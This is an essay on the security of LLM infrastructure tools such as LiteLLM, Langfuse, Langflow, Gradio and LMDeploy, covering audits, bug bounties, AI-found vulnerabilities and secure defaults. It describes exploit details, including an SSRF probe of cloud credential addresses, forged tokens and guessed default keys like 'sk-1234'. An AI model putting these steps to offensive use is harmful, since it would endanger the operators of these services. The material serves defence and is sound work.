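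Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) is an audit of Gradio, a tool for building web demonstrations of models. It lists 27 findings from four weeks of work, eight of them high severity. Several were familiar kinds of flaw, including server-side request forgery and ways to read files from a user's machine.

The auditors also took over a server belonging to Gradio's developers. Gradio lets users share a demonstration through a public link, and this server gives each user's machine the address to connect to. According to Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), a configuration mistake exposed the server's Docker controls to the internet. An attacker could have used them to redirect shared demonstrations through another server and record people's chats and uploaded files. The developers removed a lot of old code from the server, encrypted the connections,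 and added automatic code analysis and fuzz tests. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) reports that the developers fixed every risk the auditors identified and that Trail of Bits validated the fixes.

The finding that Gradio's release pipeline identified some outside add-ons by tag or branch name was rated low, but it looks more important now. The same kind of weakness let the malicious Trivy code into LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026. The low rating made some sense, since an attacker has to compromise the add-on first, but a maker that fixed only the high-severity findings would have left this weakness in place.

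The audit also missed at least one flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) describes a flaw in Gradio's Hugging Face login that affects every version from 4.16.0 until 6.6.0, including all of Gradio 5. This flaw isn't among the audit's 27 findings, and its public record appeared 16 months after the audited release. Snyk's *gradio@6.5.0 vulnerabilities* lists further server-side request forgery and path traversal flaws, though developers may have introduced those after the audit.

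### Auditors and outsiders find different flaws

LiteLLM's experience in spring 2026 supports using both an audit and a bug bounty. Veria Labs, which audited the gateway after the March compromise, found a critical flaw in how it stored records of users who had already logged in. The gateway looked up each record by the first 20 characters of the user's login token. Tokens that use the same signing method begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge one that matched another user's record. LiteLLM says that the flaw affected only an optional login method and that it fixed the flaw by using a hash of the whole token.

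Different researchers found the other two flaws that LiteLLM disclosed at the same time. The security company Lakera found that any logged-in user could change the gateway's configuration. Two researchers at iO Digital found that the gateway gave logged-in users other people's password hashes and accepted a stolen hash in place of the password.

LiteLLM fixed all three in version 1.83.0, but that version still contained CVE-2026-42208, the database flaw that let outsiders in without a key. A researcher reported it through the new bug bounty. Dholakia and Jaff had written after the March compromise that they had confirmed "no unauthenticated attacks" were possible against the gateway, but the database flaw was already in the code by then. An audit that finds no such attack doesn't show that none exists.

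A bug bounty's rules influence what researchers look for. When LiteLLM launched its bounty, it paid $500 to $3,000, and only for supply-chain flaws and access to the gateway without a login. The flaw Lakera found would have earned nothing, because an attacker needs an account to exploit it. The flaw that let Langfuse users redirect a stored provider key also required an account, so a similar flaw in LiteLLM would not have qualified either.

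A bug bounty also needs people to review the reports. huntr's *vllm-project / vllm*, a bounty page for the inference engine, shows five reports from late March 2026, all of them duplicates or not applicable. One was about getting a Llama model to write malware, which isn't a flaw in vLLM. huntr's *gradio-app / gradio* lists 43 days for reviewing a report and 76 for a fix, and shows several reports from 2025 as pending.

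### What Langfuse's list reveals

Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* lists 22 distinct flaws that outsiders have reported and its developers have fixed. It has 24 entries because three credit different people with reporting the same flaw, the redirected provider key (CVE-2026-41487). If they found it separately, it probably wasn't hard to find, and an attacker could have found it too.

The list also shows which mistakes recur. Three of the flaws are server-side request forgery, each in a different feature that contacts an outside address. The last two entries resemble the redirected provider key:

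- A user could change the address of a web callout, a request that Langfuse sends to another service, and Langfuse would send the stored header values to the new address. Headers often contain credentials.
- A user could change the address of a storage service while Langfuse kept using the stored secret key.

The developers had already fixed this problem for model providers, but it remained in at least two other features. A search for every place where Langfuse stores a secret alongside an editable address might have found these cases sooner. Another entry describes a timing mistake that could let a revoked Langfuse API key keep working, which matters to anyone replacing keys after a break-in.

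Langfuse's list of 22 flaws is poor evidence that it is unusually insecure. The list exists because Langfuse invites reports, fixes the flaws and credits the people who found them. Comet, by contrast, fixed a similar flaw in Opik only after an intruder had used it. A simple count would rank Langfuse below a company that had never heard about its own flaws.

The list gives CVE numbers for only two of the 22 flaws, so a CVE count would give a very different impression of the same product. The list also leaves out unfixed flaws and any that Langfuse's own staff found. Langfuse doesn't accept reports of denial-of-service attacks that rely on flooding the service, so the list can't show how well the service withstands them. The repeated mistakes are more informative than the total, because they show where the developers' fixes were too narrow.

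### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI has greatly reduced the work of auditing. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's code for places where user input could end up running as code. They found that the gateway's MCP feature would accept a made-up token and start a valid session (CVE-2026-59822), and confirmed that attackers could exploit this on hundreds of gateways exposed to the internet. They also found a way for a logged-in user to run code with full administrative rights (CVE-2026-59821). This was months after Veria Labs had started its audit, so the earlier work had not found every flaw.

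The best figures on what happens after AI finds a flaw come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026 and uses Claude models to search important software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
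| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. Fixing the flaws is the next bottleneck, since maintainers had fixed about one in eight of those Anthropic reported.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower figure from an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, 217 flaws had the status "fixed" and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the larger figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger figure is therefore the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen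 also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the harsh tone of its analysis.

Both figures make maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were new. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September 8 and November 2. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in that time, so the backlog seems to be growing.

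Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the reports they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this review, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still awaiting a decision. Severity ratings can also be inflated. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

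Checking each finding before reporting it seems to help. Cornelißen's own project, which uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, sends maintainers evidence that they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and self-reported, and Anthropic lacks the staff to check tens of thousands of findings this carefully.

The CVEs Anthropic has published are mostly in general software such as LibreOffice and Wireshark, so its figures don't measure how quickly LLM tools get repaired. But a case involving the inference engine llama.cpp looks similar. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* describes ten flaws in it. Cyera couldn't complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and five flaws were still unpatched on June 1, 2026. Cyera then published its own patches for those five.

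Publishing a fix has become riskier too, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) give this as the reason for releasing the most severe fixes privately first in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*. Organizations with access to the registry can upgrade before the details become public, but everyone else stays vulnerable during that time without knowing it. The plan also depends on nobody leaking the patch. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A maintainer with a long backlog could struggle to meet that deadline.

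Auditors can relieve some of the pressure by supplying fixes along with their findings. After the October compromise, Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code through a programme it runs with OpenAI. It sorted through its own findings and other researchers' reports, and proposed patches. LiteLLM planned to release the resulting fixes and advisories over three to four weeks.

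## What should maintainers and operators change first?

Maintainers of LLM tools should first require a login on every new installation, with a password unique to that installation. Operators should first find every LLM tool they run and take it off the public internet. Both steps take little effort, and they keep most strangers from reaching flaws nobody has found or fixed yet.

A maintainer's change can protect people who never read the documentation, but mostly in new installations. Operators can protect an existing server the same day and shouldn't wait for the maintainer.

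### What makers can fix for everyone

| Priority | Change | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A login with a unique password, created at installation | Takes little code and protects every function of the tool |
| 2 | Listening only on the tool's own machine by default | Takes even less code, but a browser or a container setup can get around it |
| 3 | Stored keys tied to a fixed destination | Also a small change, but mainly for tools that hold other people's keys |
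| 4 | Isolated execution of users' code | Contains the worst break-ins, but takes the most work |

Langflow's official releases now require a login. The server won't start until the operator sets a superuser password, and it no longer accepts the old default, `langflow`. An earlier version only recommended setting a password, so an operator who turned on logins could still have an insecure password.

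An installer should generate a long random key and leave no example to copy, because requiring a key doesn't help if many people use the same one. LiteLLM's gateway has no built-in master key, but nearly one in ten public gateways accepted a default key when Wiz tested them, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative routes, including attackers' guesses at the key, such as `sk-1234`.

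The login comes first because listening only on the local machine keeps scanners out but doesn't stop a web page from sending requests from inside a user's own browser. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on Langflow's automatic login warns that the default settings could let any website collect a superuser token. The request would come from the visitor's computer, so it could probably reach a Langflow server that listened only there.

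For containers, maintainers have to put the protection in the installation command. If Ollama added `127.0.0.1:` to the port option in its instructions, anyone who copied the command would get a server that only their own machine can reach.

A tool can tie a stored key to its destination by saving the key with its intended address and deleting the key if someone changes that address. Opik now works much like this. Langfuse's first fix missed two features, so maintainers should use the same code for every request that carries a stored secret. That code should also drop the secret if the receiving server redirects the request elsewhere. The only inconvenience is that administrators have to paste in the key again when they move a model to a new address.

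#### Isolating users' code

Tools for building LLM applications need isolation most, because they run users' code by design. Since version 2.0, the workflow tool n8n has by default run workflow code in a task runner, a separate process with limited access. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* also lists three related defaults: workflow code can't read the server's environment variables, file components can use only one folder, and the component that runs operating-system commands is disabled.

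How much this helps depends on where the runner is. In internal mode, the default, it shares a host with n8n, but operators can use external mode to run it in a separate container. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let attackers escape the restrictions on workflow code. In internal mode they could take over the whole n8n host, while in external mode they might reach only other tasks on the same runner.

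Other sandbox flaws support the case for a separate container. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68668*, a user who could edit workflows in n8n before version 2.0 could escape its older Python sandbox and run commands on the host. GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) describes a bypass of the checks in the newer Python runner. The bypass exposed the runner's environment variables only on servers where the operator had allowed code to read them. Maintainers should assume that someone will escape the sandbox and keep secrets out of the environment that person would reach.

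### Did safer defaults work for databases?

The best evidence that a changed default reduces exposure comes from Redis, a database that many websites use for temporary data. Redis 3.2 introduced "protected mode", which limits Redis to serving programs on the same machine unless the operator has set a password or a specific address to listen on. Programs on other machines get an error message that explains the danger and how to set up access safely.

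*An Overview of Redis Security*, by Redis creator antirez, reports that a few months later Shodan listed 2,429 servers with this version, and only three were open to strangers. That is about 0.1%, although people who install a new version quickly may also be more careful than most.

The benefit shrank as more people adopted the new versions. In a later post, antirez reported that many servers running Redis 4.0 were open even though that version had protected mode. Some ready-made machine images turned the protection off during installation, and people used those images without knowing this. He concluded that an easily disabled default reduces the number of incidents but doesn't make them rare.

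The totals are less clear. Haber (2020), writing for the company behind Redis in *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining*, credits protected mode with a "drastic improvement". But the article's counts of open servers did not fall steadily. They rose from 9,916 to 17,443 in a year, then fell to just over 8,000 in 2020. In a scan that year, Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) found that around 75% of exposed Redis servers required a password and another 9% were in protected mode. Most of the protection therefore came from passwords, though the error message may have persuaded some operators to set one.

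MongoDB's change took longer to show results. From version 2.6, its official Linux packages listened only on the local machine, and from version 3.6 all its builds did, according to MongoDB. These are the counts of servers open without a login:

| Date | Open MongoDB servers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid* |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* |
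| January 2026 | About 3,100 | Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* |

The number of open MongoDB servers rose at first, and Shodan suggested that people were upgrading but keeping their old, insecure configuration files. The new default can't explain all of the later fall of about 90%, because years of ransom attacks also taught operators to set passwords. Still, only about 1.5% of the more than 200,000 servers that Morag could see in 2026 were open.

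Insecure settings persist when people copy setups that contain them. Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a public image library, that make MongoDB listen on every network address. This exposes the database only if the operator also opens the port, but two of the projects had more than 15,000 downloads each.

Langflow could have the same problem, because an existing configuration file that turns on automatic login overrides the new default. Maintainers should therefore correct their own example files and make the upgrade process check for old settings that undo the protection.

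### What each operator must do

Operators can't rely on makers for the following steps, which are in order of priority:

1. List every LLM tool, with its version, its owner and the secrets it holds.
2. Put the tools on a private network.
3. Patch quickly, starting with anything outsiders can still reach.
4. Replace broad keys with narrow ones that expire and have spending limits, and test that revoking them works.
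5. Limit outgoing traffic.
6. Redact traces and delete them sooner.

An inventory should come first, because teams can't patch servers they don't know about. It should include test servers and internal experiments, since LiteLLM's October compromise began with one of these. It should also list components, exact package versions and the models that still use pickle.

Operators should move these tools to a private network before patching them, because a private network also protects against flaws with no fix, such as the one attackers used against Langflow in March 2026. They can put a staff-only tool behind a company VPN and a public tool behind their own web server, which passes on only the requests customers need.

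### How quickly do attackers use a new flaw?

Attackers can start within half a day, even if the tool isn't especially popular. LMDeploy is an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory with fewer than 8,000 stars on GitHub. It can serve models that read images, and users can submit an image by its web address. The server fetched any address it received, including private ones inside the owner's network. This server-side request forgery flaw is CVE-2026-33626.

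Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the timeline (in UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| April 18, 15:09 | LMDeploy's own repository publishes the advisory |
| April 21, 15:04 | GitHub's main advisory database lists it |
| April 22, 03:35 | An attacker first tries the flaw on Sysdig's decoy server |

The attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the main listing. Nobody had published exploit code on the major sites, but the advisory identified the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the advisory appeared, so the company could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

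The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, apparently using the image feature to map the private network behind the server. In place of an image, the first request gave the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines collect temporary credentials. The attacker then tried the usual ports for Redis, MySQL and web administration pages, and a public service that would show whether the server could reach the internet. Another request went to an LMDeploy function that disconnects one engine from another.

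An operator who patches once a month, or even within the three days CISA gives federal agencies for the most dangerous flaws, would have been too late. The main listing appeared in the afternoon in Europe and the attack came before dawn, so a small company without night staff could have followed a same-day rule and still patched too late.

Operators could learn of flaws earlier by subscribing to security notices from each tool's own repository. Going by the first row of the timeline, subscribers to LMDeploy's notices could have learned of the flaw three and a half days before the attack, instead of half a day before. A company with a good inventory knows which repositories to watch.

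Operators who can't upgrade immediately can often block the vulnerable feature. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests turning off the image models or using a proxy to remove image addresses from requests. It also recommends requiring version 2 of Amazon's credential service, which makes a program get a session token before it can read credentials. Getting the token takes a different type of request, which attackers couldn't send through the LMDeploy flaw. An attacker who runs code on the machine can send it, so operators should also set the service's hop limit to 1, which stops ordinary containers from reaching the service.

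### Keys, outgoing traffic and traces

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit instead of sharing the gateway's master key. Operators should also set a spending limit in their model provider account, because someone who steals the provider key can bypass the gateway and its budgets.

Expiry dates limit the damage when someone copies a key and nobody notices. If a virtual key allows $20 a day and lasts a week, a thief can spend about $140. With no expiry date, the thief could spend about $7,300 in a year.

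Revocation needs testing because a company can leave a key active by mistake, as LiteLLM did with its leaked master key. A simple test is to replace one key, confirm that the application still works, and then check that a request with the old key fails. Doing this for each type of key also shows how long a real replacement would take.

The drill should include login sessions. Turning off Langflow's automatic login doesn't cancel sessions or API keys that the server has already issued. A year-long superuser token that an attacker took in July 2026 could work until July 2027. Replacing the secret key that signs the tokens should end those sessions in a standard setup, but the operator also has to delete any API keys the attacker created.

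Limits on outgoing traffic should allow a tool to contact only listed destinations. Blocking particular programs isn't enough. On the LiteLLM server that Microsoft investigated, the attacker's code tried three ways of sending out the stolen secrets in case one failed.

Limits on outgoing traffic don't block every way of retrieving stolen data. On the Kestra server, the attacker's script saved what it collected in Kestra's own data store, where the attacker could probably read it through the normal interface. Records of outgoing traffic can also give early warning of an attack. Several days before anyone ran code on the RAGFlow server, it contacted a service that attackers use to test for server-side request forgery.

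The operator should identify which trace data engineers use and remove the rest before it reaches the monitoring platform. The online shop could keep the model's name, the response time and the policy passage, along with the coded order number and the refund amount. It could remove names, addresses and the raw order record, and delete the customer's words sooner than the other data it keeps.

A shorter retention period protects even the details that redaction misses. If the shop handles 500 conversations a day, keeping traces for a year means storing 182,500 conversations, compared with 7,000 for two weeks. Backups and exported test sets need the same deletion date, or the old conversations will remain there.

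### The shop before and after

Suppose an engineer at the shop hurriedly set up Langflow, LiteLLM, vLLM and Langfuse in containers on one rented cloud machine. Langflow is exposed to the public internet and calls LiteLLM with the master key. Langflow can also read and change every order, and it has the one password that protects all the tools' databases. The machine also has permission to read the shop's backups.

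An intruder who runs code in Langflow can reach nearly everything. The table shows what each change takes away:

| Change | Within the intruder's reach before | Within reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A forgotten test server with a copy of last year's orders | Nothing there, because the shop has deleted it |
| Private network with rules for each connection | Every port on the other tools, including vLLM's address for changing the model | LiteLLM's address for model requests, the order service and Langflow's own database |
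| Separate database passwords | LiteLLM's stored keys and all of Langfuse's traces | Only what is in Langflow's database |
| Virtual key with a $20 daily budget and a one-week life | Every model, plus administrative control of the gateway | Two models, with about $140 of spending on a copied key |
| Order lookup that requires an order number and postcode | Every order, with the power to change it | Orders for which the intruder has both details |
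| Limits on outgoing traffic, including the cloud credential service | Any internet address and the shop's backups | Approved services only |
| Isolated component code, if the maker supports it | Every secret that Langflow holds | The secrets that the affected component needs |
| Redaction and two-week retention | A year of full conversations, if the intruder finds another way into Langfuse | Two weeks of conversations with most private details removed |
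| Tested revocation | Copied keys that may work for months | Copied keys that work until staff finish a rehearsed replacement |
| Rapid patching | The same flaw, whenever the intruder wants to return | No access through that flaw |

The private network also prevents a stranger scanning the internet from reaching Langflow directly. The stranger has to get in another way, such as through the website, an employee's account or a poisoned package.

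Even after these changes, an intruder who controls Langflow could read customers' questions as they arrive and change the chatbot's answers. They could also look up a customer's order using the order number and postcode from the conversation. Langflow needs this access to work, so the shop still has to watch it for unusual behaviour.

The shop should make the network, password and virtual-key changes first because they remove the largest risks and use features the tools already have. Building the restricted order lookup takes programming, and isolation depends on Langflow's developers.

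### Costs and objections

#### Friction for newcomers

Safer defaults make a tool harder to try. In his slides, antirez lists a server that won't start without a password as one of the downsides of security, and he stresses how much a user's first experience matters. Langflow now won't start without a password.

Existing users who upgrade Langflow without preparing may be locked out of the account that owns their flows, because automatic login gave it a password they never saw. To recover, they have to turn automatic login back on while they set a new password, and some will probably leave it on.

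Maintainers can reduce this friction while still requiring a login. An installer can create the password and open the browser with the user already logged in, and an upgrade can prompt for a new password before it turns off the old login. n8n let users test several of its new defaults before version 2.0 and documented how to reverse most of them. Letting operators opt out weakens the protection, but those who opt out at least do so deliberately.

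#### Unpaid maintainers

Volunteers don't owe anyone a sandbox, which can take months to build. Most of the other changes need little code, but often the hard part is deciding to inconvenience current users, and money doesn't solve that. In early 2012, a user asked MongoDB's developers to add one line to a configuration file so that the database would listen only locally. The developers took more than two years to address the request, according to SecurityWeek. n8n says its improvements had to wait for a major version because each one could break existing setups.

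Money helps with review and emergency response. The two specialists who worked with LiteLLM's maintainers after the March compromise hold paid security roles at the Python Software Foundation, funded by Alpha-Omega, a project that pays for open-source security work. PyPI asks companies that depend on it to contribute. A company that makes money with a free builder or gateway could likewise fund that project, or pay one of its own engineers to write and review fixes. Makers that sell their tools have less of an excuse, and EU law will require them to provide secure defaults from December 2027.

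#### Lost debugging detail

Engineers will sometimes need a detail that the shop has deleted. The shop can reduce this problem by running its automated grader on the original conversation, inside its own network, and storing only the grade and the redacted trace. The grader could then check a refund against the order without sending the customer's name or the full order to the monitoring platform.

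To diagnose a recurring fault, an engineer could record one flow in full for a day and limit who can read the results. This won't help with a one-off fault from three weeks ago, but that seems acceptable for a refund chatbot. A company that has to explain important decisions months later may need to keep more records, in a separate store with tighter access controls.

#### Patching at once or waiting

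Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept out the malicious releases of LiteLLM and of another package, telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But the attack on LMDeploy came after half a day, so no single waiting period is safe in every case.

A better rule is to delay routine releases but not security fixes for tools that outsiders can reach. Before skipping the delay, the operator should check that the project's advisory names the fixed version. With pip, the operator can skip the delay for that one installation by using `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` and an exact version number.

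The rule is easier to follow if few tools are public. If LMDeploy had been on a private network where only the gateway could send it requests, the shop could have removed image addresses from requests at the gateway that evening and tested the new version in the morning.
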